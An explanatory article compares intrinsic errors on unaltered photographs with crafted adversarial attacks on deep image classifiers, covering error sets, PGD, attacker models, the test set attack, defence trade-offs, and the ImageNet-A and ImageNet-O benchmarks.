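# Intrinsic errors and crafted attacks in image classification: what each shows about the weaknesses of deep networks

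## Two kinds of error and how they are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". For more than a decade the best classifiers have been deep neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled pictures. Researchers study these networks' mistakes in two rather separate ways. Some collect ordinary photographs that a network gets wrong. Others attack the network with images built to make it fail, often by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers disagree about which kind of mistake reveals more about the weaknesses of deep networks, and whether the two have the same cause.

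An *intrinsic error* is a wrong answer on an image that nobody altered or made to fool the model. A *crafted attack* is an input that someone designed to make the model make a mistake.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour picture as a set of numbers. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, each pixel has three numbers between 0 and 255, for the strength of red, green and blue. A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high therefore has 3,072 numbers.

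The simplest kind of classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying each number in the image by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant, the bias. Each class has its own weights and bias, and the class with the highest score is the answer. In a lecture, Batra works through an example with three classes and four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The same calculation gives 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide shows 61.95, which leaves out the bias), so the answer is "dog". The course slides of Stanford CS231n (2025) use the same method on a small photograph, computing ten class scores from 3,072 numbers.

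A deep network stacks many such layers, with a simple non-linear step between them, such as replacing every negative total with zero. The last layer again produces one score per class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and researchers treat the largest as the network's confidence in its answer.

Training sets a network's weights $\theta$ using a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network gives little confidence to the correct label $y$ of image $x$. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times across all the training images.

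### Benchmarks and test error

Most experiments in this field use one of two image collections, CIFAR-10 or the much larger ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest based on ImageNet that began in 2010 and drew teams from more than fifty institutions. The data for the 2012 to 2014 contests cover 1,000 classes, with 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld.

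Test error is the share of test images on which the network's answer differs from the label. When there are a thousand classes, some of them very similar, researchers use two measures of it. Top-1 error counts every image for which the network's first answer is wrong, while top-5 error counts an image only if the right label is missing from the network's five best guesses. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports both. On CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky's page gives an early baseline of 11% error, and by 2019 an ordinarily trained network had about 5% error.

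That 5% is an average over images from the same source as the test set, so it doesn't measure how often the model errs on images from elsewhere. A difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later given is called a *distribution shift*. Drawing on earlier work, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) warn in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that ImageNet's test images tend to be simple, clear close-ups and so may be easier to classify than what a camera captures in the world.

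### Two senses of "adversarial example"

An input that fools a model is usually called an "adversarial example", a term with a broad and a narrow sense. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the broad sense, taken from earlier work by Ian Goodfellow and others, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to cause a mistake. An advertisement that a spammer draws from scratch to get past a filter therefore counts. In this sense, an adversarial example is the same thing as a crafted attack.

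Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a correctly classified image with a slight change that makes the network misclassify it. The change is called a perturbation, and when someone optimises it to cause the error, the result is a *perturbation attack*. The spammer's advertisement falls outside this definition because it is not an altered version of a correctly classified image.

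*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a geometric version of the narrow sense, in which every error close enough to a clean image is an adversarial example, even if nobody searched for it. The two senses therefore overlap, but neither contains the other, and a claim about "adversarial examples" can be true in one sense and false in the other.

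### The error set

Ford and colleagues define the *error set* $E$ of a classifier as all the inputs it misclassifies. Each network has its own $E$, and retraining changes it. The definition requires every input considered to have a correct answer, but most arrays of 3,072 numbers look like television static and have none. Ford and colleagues therefore consider only altered copies of real images and assume that the alteration doesn't change the correct label. This assumption is safe for faint noise but becomes less reliable as the change grows, because a very noisy picture may no longer show anything recognizable.

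Two measures follow. The first is the probability that a random image from a stated source $q$ falls outside the error set:

$$P_{x\sim q}[x \notin E]$$

Ford and colleagues call this corruption robustness because $q$ in their work is a source of images with random noise or other damage. If $q$ is instead the ordinary source of clean photographs, which they call $p$, the measure is accuracy, or one minus the test error.

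The second is the probability that a clean image lies farther than a distance $\epsilon$ from the nearest error:

$$P_{x\sim p}[d(x,E) > \epsilon]$$

They call this measure adversarial robustness. Gilmer and colleagues report that the literature often uses the same name for the opposite quantity, the share of images on which an attack succeeds, in which case a higher figure means a less robust model.

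Distance here usually means an *lp norm*. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to the numbers in an image. Its lp norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

This is ordinary straight-line distance when $p = 2$. As $p$ grows, the largest change counts for more, and the l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Researchers also use "l0" for the count of numbers that changed, though it is not strictly a norm. Raising all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 1 makes a change that nobody would notice, with an l∞ size of 1 and an l2 size of about 55. Raising a single number by 55 gives nearly the same l2 size but an l∞ size of 55.

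None of these norms matches human perception well. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image by one pixel. A viewer would barely notice the shift, but for most images it is a large change in any lp norm. Researchers still use these norms because they are easy to state and compute.

### Ten made-up images

In an invented example with ten test images, distance is measured in the l∞ norm on the 0-to-255 scale. The exact distance from each image to $E$ is known, and each image has one copy with random noise added.

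| Image | Answer on clean image | Answer on noisy copy | Distance to nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| 2 | right | right | 1 |
| 3 | right | wrong | 2 |
| 4 | right | right | 3 |
| 5 | right | right | 5 |
| 6 | right | wrong | 6 |
| 7 | right | right | 9 |
| 8 | right | right | 12 |
| 9 | right | right | 15 |
| 10 | right | right | 20 |

The first measure is 9/10 = 0.9 on the clean images and 7/10 = 0.7 on the noisy copies. The second measure is 0.6 at $\epsilon = 4$, because images 5 to 10 are farther than 4 from an error. At $\epsilon = 8$ it is 0.4, because only images 7 to 10 are farther than 8 from one. Authors often rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 becomes 8/255. The second measure equals the clean accuracy when $\epsilon$ is 0 and never rises as $\epsilon$ increases.

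The classifier labels image 2 correctly both with and without random noise, but a well-chosen change of at most 1 per number causes an error. Random noise is much larger but rarely points in a direction that causes an error.

### How gradient search finds a perturbation

The last column of the table is the hardest to compute. Ford and colleagues note that computing it exactly means solving an NP-hard problem for every image, which is impractical for large networks. Researchers instead search for errors and report the nearest one they find.

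The four-pixel classifier shows the idea behind the search. It scores "dog" 534.7 points above "cat". Lowering each of the first three pixels by 1 and raising the fourth by 1 shrinks that lead by 7.1. No other change of at most 1 per pixel shrinks it more, because each pixel moves in the direction that favors "cat" over "dog". In a deep network, the best direction changes as the image changes, so the search has to take small steps and recompute the direction after each one.

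The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes, for instance all those with an l∞ norm of at most $\epsilon$. The search starts at a random point within that limit around the clean image $x$. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels while the weights stay fixed. (Training does the reverse: it changes the weights to lower the loss, and the attack changes the pixels to raise it.) Every number then moves by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Any number that has strayed too far from its original value goes back to the limit, which is the projection, the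 $\Pi$ in the formula. Then the next step begins. In their robustness tests Ford and colleagues ran 100 steps of size $\epsilon/25$. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ and stops.

A search of this kind can miss errors, which can only make the reported robustness too high. If it overlooked the error at distance 6 from image 6 and found only one at distance 10, the reported robustness at $\epsilon = 8$ would be 0.5 instead of 0.4. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that better attacks showed to be less robust than their inventors had reported.

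Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other attack that uses only gradients will do much better, but grant that a gradient-based search could miss isolated worse errors.

### Cases in between

Many studies use images that fall between an untouched photograph and a perturbation attack. These images can be ordered by how much someone has altered their pixels.

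Intrinsic errors can occur on ordinary test images, on photographs staged for testing, and on images selected because a model fails on them. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet, a staged test set of crowd-sourced pictures with controls on background, rotation and viewpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images in ImageNet-A by *adversarial filtration*, which means gathering many photographs, running a chosen network on them and keeping only those it gets wrong. Nobody has altered the pixels, so a mistake on such an image is still an intrinsic error. However, the error rate on the whole set does not estimate how often the network errs in general, because the filter has removed the images it classified correctly.

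Errors on randomly corrupted images are strictly neither intrinsic errors nor crafted attacks, because someone altered the images but without using a model to choose the changes. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet validation images, including noise, blur and simulated weather, each at five strengths.

Image corruption that is hard to see can still greatly reduce accuracy. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy pictures against the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It was right 57% of the time when they added the noise directly in memory, but only 10% of the time on the public copies of the same test, which had also gone through JPEG compression. On one picture, its answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%. Nobody had attacked that image, so an answer that changes after a barely visible alteration does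 not prove that there was an attack.

At the far end are images altered by optimisation, such as the output of PGD.

Ranking the cases by how much they depend on the model would swap filtration and random corruption in this order. Filtration depends on a model's answers but leaves the pixels unchanged, while random corruption changes the pixels and does not depend on the model.

### The 2016 meaning of "natural adversarial image"

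Hendrycks and colleagues use "natural adversarial example" for an unaltered photograph that a classifier gets wrong. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) had earlier used a similar term, "natural adversarial image", for a photograph that the network gets wrong but would get right after an imperceptible change. They introduced it in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, where they asked whether the usual perturbation attack could be reversed to correct errors. In terms of the error set, their images lie inside $E$ and very close to its boundary, whereas the photographs of Hendrycks and colleagues can lie anywhere inside $E$.

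Rozsa and colleagues trained 40 networks on a collection of celebrity faces, each to detect one attribute such as "young" or "wearing hat". They then searched for tiny changes to the misclassified images that would correct the mistakes, and accepted a change only if the original and altered images scored high enough on a measure of visual similarity. (The paper prints the condition as a score below the threshold, presumably by mistake, since the score rises with similarity.) Nearly 73% of the misclassified training images could be corrected this way. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) kept both the term and the figure in *Facial Attributes*.

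Many of these errors persisted after longer training. In a sample of 1,000 training images, the search found 2,918 correctable mistakes across all attributes after two passes through the data, and 1,639 of them were still correctable mistakes when training ended. Some attributes, such as "attractive" and "big nose", are matters of opinion, so some of these errors may be disagreements with whoever labelled the face.

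## The attacker that each kind of study assumes

A classifier's error set stays the same once training ends, but the harm its errors do depends on who picks the inputs. People who photograph cats for pleasure will occasionally come across an error, but an attacker can search for one and use it again. Security researchers therefore write down what an attacker wants, knows and can do in an *attacker model*, or threat model. Papers on perturbation attacks often omit this model, and Gilmer and colleagues wrote their 2018 paper largely to change that.

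### Goal, knowledge and order of play

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. The difference matters on ImageNet, where some of the thousand classes are dog breeds that look much alike, so an untargeted attack can succeed by making the network mistake one breed of terrier for another. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, therefore counted only targeted attacks when they tested a new defence on ImageNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, objected that this is an easier test for a defence to pass, since any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

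The attacker's assumed knowledge of the network ranges from complete to very limited. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and training data. A black-box attacker has neither but can submit images and see the network's answers, sometimes only a limited number of times. (Kannan and colleagues use "black box" more strictly, for an attacker who can't even submit images.) An attacker can ignore extra knowledge, so a defence should never do better against an attacker who knows more. Some papers have reported defences that do, which Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion and take as a sign that the defence was not tested thoroughly.

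The result can depend on whether the attacker or the defender has to commit first. If the attacker must choose a method first, the defender can collect examples of what it produces and train a model to handle them. If the defender goes first, the model has to withstand any attack devised later. Several published methods for detecting attacks seemed to work until other researchers designed new attacks to evade them. Spammers and the developers of email filters have been adapting to each other in this way for decades.

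### What the attacker may submit

The remaining part of the attacker model is the action space, the range of inputs that the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five action spaces and looked for a realistic example of each.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
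| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Image spam, which has to deliver its advertisement |
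| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The first two kinds of attacker must work from a starting image they are given, while the other three make or choose their own. The limits on an attacker depend mostly on who else is looking. People who pirate a pay-per-view match can crop the picture, put a wide border round it or film a television screen, because their viewers want to see the match and will tolerate the changes. A thief alone with a stolen phone is unconstrained, because nobody is there to become suspicious. The attacker in the face-recognition example would also be unconstrained if no guards were present.

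Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service whose attackers need to make undetectable changes to an image. Many attackers would benefit from subtlety, which could give them deniability or more time before anyone noticed. But if a subtle change failed, they could make a more obvious one or start from a different image.

*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) proposes an ad network as the attacker, trying to get past ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. The network can download the blocker and study it. It has particular advertisements to show, so it cannot keep trying new ones until one gets through, and it wants readers to notice nothing odd. The researchers altered advertisements, the small logos that mark them and other page content, and misled seven detectors with a 100% success rate.

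This example fits the perturbation attacker well because the starting image is fixed and the attacker has full knowledge of the model. It fits less well on undetectability. Readers have no original to compare with the altered advertisement, so it only has to look normal, not identical to the original. Strictly, the case may belong with content-preserving perturbations, but it is still much closer to the attacker in the research literature than anything Gilmer and colleagues had found.

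### The standard rules of perturbation research

Despite the missing example, Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty defence papers that follow nearly the same rules, whether or not their authors spelled them out. The attacker receives a random image $x$ with the correct label $y$, from the same source as the test set. The attacker may add a change $\delta$ whose lp norm is at most $\epsilon$. The defender moves first, so the classifier $f$ is already fixed. Within these rules the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most:

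$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta, y)$$

PGD is one way to search for it. The usual score is the share of images on which the change it finds leads to a wrong answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p(x,y)}\big[\mathbb{1}\big(f(x+\delta_{adv}) \neq y\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. If the search were perfect, this score would equal one minus the adversarial robustness that Ford and colleagues define.

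The score is an average over starting images, but it assumes the worst possible change $\delta$ to each one. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that the attacker chooses only $\delta$, while the starting image is random. An attacker who could also choose the image would pick one that the model already gets wrong and would not need to change it.

Of the five action spaces, indistinguishable perturbation is the closest to the standard rules, but the rules describe it badly because an lp norm is a poor measure of what people see. Two images can be at the same l2 distance from a photograph while one looks almost untouched and the other plainly damaged, so a larger $\epsilon$ doesn't solve the problem.

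A defence that works under these rules can fail completely under others. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on a network from Mądry and colleagues that reads handwritten digits and had learned by *adversarial training*, in which the training program attacks the network as it learns and trains it on the resulting images. It was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had yet broken it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change the background pixels by any amount, as long as the digit itself stayed intact, accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attacker, who knew nothing about the network and drew a line across the picture at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Both results were expected, because Mądry and colleagues had trained the network only against small changes, but a person posting a forbidden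 picture would be free to use either method.

Goodfellow and two colleagues introduced the norm limit as a toy problem because it made scoring easy, and they hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences instead overfitted to the score and did not seem to carry over. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, still describes small perturbations as a "toy" problem on which progress has been slow.

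Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest without a random starting image or a norm limit. The attacker has full access to the model and may submit any image that human judges unanimously consider an obvious bird or an obvious bicycle. The model may answer "bird" or "bicycle" or decline to answer, and it loses if it makes a single confident mistake. It must also classify 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, which prevents it from declining every image. The first model to go undefeated for 90 days would win the main prize. The attacker may submit an unaltered photograph that the model gets wrong or an image produced by PGD, so the contest treats intrinsic errors and perturbation attacks the same way.

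### No attacker, or one who only selects

An ordinary test set involves no attacker. The people who collect the images do not use the model to choose them, and they draw each image independently from the same source.

A filtered test set assumes an unusual attacker, who can search a large stock of photographs for ones that fool a model but cannot alter their pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues, who filtered ImageNet-A with a common network called ResNet-50, defend the test set partly by appealing to this kind of attacker. They share the view that the standard rules are unrealistic because attackers are often free to submit whatever they like. They argue that an attacker can fool an unfamiliar model without computing gradients, by reusing images known to fool another model.

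The selecting attacker can choose an image but not change it, while the perturbation attacker of the standard rules can only change an image it is given, so neither is simply stronger. A model could do well against one and badly against the other, so a study of one does not show how the model would do against both. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who can both choose and change the image.

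### The test set attack

The simplest attacker who selects images rather than altering them submits test images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the *test set attack* and recommend it as a check on any proposed rules for attackers. If the rules allow it, every defence with some test error will eventually lose. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects hot dogs in pictures, have fooled it in much this way with everyday objects.

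If the images are independent draws and the model's error rate is $r$, the chance of at least one error in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Against a model with 8% error, an attacker needs nine tries for a better than even chance of success. The probability is 48.7% after eight tries and 52.8% after nine. If a defence against perturbation attacks has raised the error on ordinary images to 13%, five tries are enough, with a probability of 50.2%. The average number of tries needed for a success is $1/r$, where $r$ is the error rate, or 12.5 for the first model and 7.7 for the second. These averages are higher than nine and five because an unlucky attacker may need many tries. These figures assume that the tries are independent, which ten photographs of the same cat would not be.

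Error does rise by this much in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on 200 ImageNet classes, and it classified 89.22% of ordinary test images correctly. Adversarial training against ten-step PGD lowered that to 81.88%. By the formula, the attacker then needs four tries instead of seven for a better than even chance of success. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven defence papers whose methods raised test error and conclude that each method made its model more vulnerable to this attacker.

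The attacker need not stop at one error. Goodfellow considers one who finds a mistake and then submits the same image over and over. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 2% error lasts 50 tries on average. If the attacker may submit 10,000 images in all, nearly all of the remaining 9,950 are errors. He gives the resulting error rate as

$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of images, which comes to 99.5% here. To hold $\tilde r$ down to 5%, he calculates, the ordinary error rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. He suspects that on many tasks no classifier could be that accurate, because some images are truly ambiguous.

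When errors are rare, the formula underestimates the error rate an attacker can cause, because it assumes that every attacker takes exactly the average time to find a mistake. At an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000, roughly a third of attackers would never find one, but many others would find one early and exploit it for thousands of tries. Averaging over all attackers gives an error rate of about 38%. Lowering that average to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 100,000, which strengthens Goodfellow's point.

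The test set attack is harder to use when the attacker needs a particular wrong label or when a failed try is risky. For a particular label, Goodfellow suggests dividing $r$ by the number of classes as a rough guide, which raises the expected number of tries on CIFAR-10 from 50 to 500. The risk of a failed try depends on the setting. Somebody who keeps turning up at a guarded door in different patterned glasses, hoping that the face-recognition system will mistake them for an employee, risks arrest. If that system is on sale, they can buy a copy and test the glasses at home instead. Failed tries are less risky for an attacker testing faked pictures against an automatic detector, who can upload them from anonymous accounts and see which ones it flags.

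### Goodfellow's dissent

The 2018 paper concludes from the test set attack that a defender should reduce errors of every kind. It argues that a model that is wrong over a larger volume of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed and set out his own view in a subsection.

He argues that in most cases the volume of the errors is irrelevant. Ordinary use depends on how often the model meets an error, while security depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether the attacker can repeat them and whether many models share them. His example is the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack. The altered images it can produce have no volume in the space of possible images, much as a line on a page has no area. Someone picking arrays of pixels at random would never land on one, but an attacker can compute one in a moment,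 and it will very probably work against most undefended models.

Brown and colleagues estimate what share of all possible images lies within 16 steps per pixel, on the 0-to-255 scale, of any image in an ImageNet test set. Their formula gives about one in $10^{47,354}$, although the paper prints $10^{4494}$, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Every perturbation attack on those test images within that limit produces an image in this tiny region, so a defender could halve the total volume of errors without removing any of the errors in the region.

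The volume argument also has some merit, because nobody can list in advance all the ways attackers will search for errors, and a model with fewer errors everywhere leaves less for them to find. In 2019 Goodfellow replied that reducing the number of errors is not enough, because an attacker who can repeat an attack needs only one error. He called any model that stays fixed after release a "sitting duck" and recommended models that keep changing while in use.

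His simplest example stores every image it receives and gives no answer when an image is repeated. This keeps the error rate under the test set attack at or below $r$. He does not propose it for practical use. Two people may legitimately submit the same email to a spam filter, and an attacker can add a little noise to a copy so that it no longer matches. An attacker with a copy of the model could also collect thousands of different errors beforehand and use each one once.

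The dispute is more about how to fix the weakness than about what it is. Goodfellow agrees that adversarial training does not defend against the test set attack and often makes it slightly easier. By his criteria, an intrinsic error can also be as useful to an attacker as a crafted one, because an unaltered photograph that fools the model every time is easy to reuse, and anyone with enough photographs can find one.

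### How often an attacker must be present

Goodfellow also proposed a way to decide whether a defence is worth the accuracy it loses on ordinary inputs. The designer estimates what share of inputs will come from attackers, which is usually somewhere between none and all, and chooses the model that does best on that mix.

Let $q$ be the share of inputs that come from an attacker who follows the assumed rules. A model with accuracy $a$ on clean images and $b$ under attack then has an overall accuracy of $(1-q)a + qb$. Suppose that a defence lowers clean accuracy by $L$ and raises accuracy under attack by $G$. It costs $(1-q)L$ on the clean inputs and earns $qG$ on the attacked ones. The two are equal when

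$$q = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

and the defence pays only if attackers are more common than that.

The two models from the test set attack have clean accuracies of 92% and 87%. If a perturbation attack cuts the first to 0% and the second to 45%, then $L$ is 5 points, $G$ is 45 points and $q$ is 5/50, or 10%. At that share, each model classifies 82.8% of inputs correctly.

The published break-even figure is a little lower. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot for adversarial logit pairing, a defence that Kannan and colleagues proposed. It adds a penalty to adversarial training whenever the network gives different class scores to an image and its attacked copy. According to the plot, this defence is a better choice than an undefended network only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack from 0.7% to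 27.9%, a gain of 27.2 points. If the plot uses those numbers, a break-even of 7.1% implies a loss of about 2.1 points on clean images. Both the gain and the loss are smaller than those of the invented defence.

The plot includes a third network, trained adversarially without the penalty. It was more accurate than logit pairing on clean images and more robust than the undefended network, but it was not the best choice at any value of $q$. Its accuracy under attack in the ImageNet tests was only 3.9%, too small a gain to make up for what it lost elsewhere.

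All such calculations depend on $G$, and a weak attack makes $G$ look too large. Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD on the logit-pairing models that Kannan and colleagues had released, using up to 1,000 steps where the original tests had stopped at 10, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Even if the same attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero, the gain would be only 0.6 points, and with a loss of 2.1 points the break-even share would rise from 7.1% to about 78%. Kannan and colleagues told them that the published results came from other, unreleased models, so the new figure does not strictly refute the old one, but it does show how much a more thorough attack can change $q$. The problem has persisted, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes the methods for testing attacks as still lagging behind the attacks in rigour and consistency.

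The formula also gives every mistake the same weight. If a mistake under attack is $c$ times as harmful as an ordinary one, $G$ becomes $cG$. With $c = 10$, the break-even share in the invented example falls from 10% to about 1.1%, so a defence may be worthwhile even where attacks are rare. $c$ can also be less than 1, as with a spam filter, where losing an important email is worse than letting an advertisement through.

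Finally, the value of $G$ applies to only one particular attacker. Suppose instead that the attacker ignores the norm limit and repeats a single unaltered photograph that the model gets wrong. Over a long enough run, accuracy on those inputs approaches zero with or without the defence. $G$ is then zero or slightly negative and $q$ is 1 or more, so no number of attackers would justify the loss of clean accuracy.

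## The case for studying errors on unaltered images

A network that has never met an attacker still makes mistakes, and some researchers think those mistakes are the better guide to what is wrong with it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some unaltered photographs defeat classifiers that do well on ordinary tests.
2. Photographs that fool one classifier usually fool others that played no part in finding them.
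3. The mistakes fall into kinds that a person can describe, such as answering from the background instead of the object.
4. The mistakes therefore come from general faults in how networks learn to recognise objects, and studying them should show what to fix.

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet-A, the filtered test set that Hendrycks and colleagues built. They defend it partly on security grounds, but the four steps would apply equally to a network that nobody attacks.

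### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that confusing any two of them would be a serious mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals more about a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out classes that had changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod", classes that often serve as a backdrop, such as "valley", and classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb".

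They then downloaded pictures of each class from iNaturalist, where users post and label wildlife photographs, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and from the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test images were too few to use alone, because the first filter would have left some classes with none.

Two versions of ResNet-50 filtered the pictures. One had extra training on the 200 classes, and the other kept its original training but had its outputs restricted to those classes. Each network classified ten crops of every picture. The filter removed a picture if either network classified any crop correctly, or if it gave the right class a confidence above 15%, even if its answer was wrong.

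Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, turned up far more often than others, so Hendrycks and colleagues applied a second filter that kept at most 15 pictures of each confusion. Finally, people chose pictures from the shortlist by hand, checking that each was of good quality, had a valid label and showed only one class. Graduate students did the labelling over several months.

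For dragonflies, the process began with 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist. A basic filter left 8,925, and the automatic shortlist had 1,452. Hendrycks and colleagues picked 80 for the test set, about one in a thousand of the original pictures, although they say that hundreds more would have been suitable. The full test set has 7,500 pictures across 200 classes.

### How other networks scored

A typical classifier correctly labels more than 90% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues then used ImageNet-A to test networks that had not been involved in the filtering.

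| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

The newly trained ResNet-50 had the same design as the networks in the filter but different weights, so its score of about 2% means that the errors do not depend on the chance details of one training run. DenseNet-121 has a different design and did no better. DeiT-base is a vision transformer and does not use convolutions, the sliding pattern detectors that all the other networks in the table rely on. It had the best score but still misclassified more than 70% of the images.

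These scores are good evidence of *transfer*, meaning that inputs chosen to fool one model also fool others, but much weaker evidence of how good each network is. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, AlexNet, which dates from 2012, scores 56% and ResNet-50 scores 76%, according to *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). On ImageNet-A the two are almost level. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that accuracy on ImageNet-A, plotted against ordinary accuracy, bends sharply at about the level of ResNet-50, and attributes this to the filtering.

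A weak network mostly succeeds on easy pictures, but the filter has already removed those because ResNet-50 also gets them right. A stronger network also gets some pictures right that ResNet-50 gets wrong, and only those can raise its score. DeiT-base would have scored close to zero if it had done the filtering, so its 28.2% is partly a measure of how far it surpasses ResNet-50. Newer models surpass ResNet-50 by much more, and Taesiri and colleagues measured 71% for CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the internet.

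Hendrycks and colleagues built a companion set, ImageNet-O, to test whether a network has low confidence on objects outside its classes, which accuracy can't measure. It contains 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's thousand classes, such as verdigris, the green coating on old copper. These pictures fall outside the error set because no class is correct for them. A network can indicate that a picture fits none of its classes only by giving them all low confidence. The researchers kept pictures on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident.

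Other networks were scored on how well low confidence separated these pictures from ordinary ones. Guessing scores about 17% on this measure, and perfect separation scores 100%. DenseNet-121 scored 16.1%, no better than guessing, and DeiT-base scored 24.8%. High confidence on a strange picture therefore also carries over from one network to another, at least for pictures chosen to produce it.

### The kinds of failure

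Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and described the mistakes they saw. One network labels a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture has no pumpkin or carved face. They describe several similar cases as overgeneralisation, in which networks apply the label "sundial" to shadows, "bicycle" to tricycles, and "keyboard" or "calculator" to digital clocks.

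Colour and texture account for other mistakes. For example, a network labelled a black and white dragonfly a skunk. Hendrycks and colleagues recoloured a picture that a network had confidently called a banana, and the network then named the object correctly. This is only one picture, but recolouring is a better test than inspecting the image and guessing the cause, because it changes the colour while the object stays the same.

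Backgrounds are the third source of error. Networks associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. In training, the label applies to the whole picture, with no indication of which part is the object.

The network's predictions can also be unstable. In a series of frames of one swimming alligator, they included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

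*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same argument, naming texture, overgeneralisation and misleading cues as neglected faults. It adds that filtering out pictures a network can classify from a simple cue shows how well the network does without that cue. This is true of a cow on grass, which a network can get right by noticing the grass. However, the filter also removes every picture the network got right by recognising the object, so a low score on the remaining pictures doesn't show which of the two methods the network used on the removed ones.

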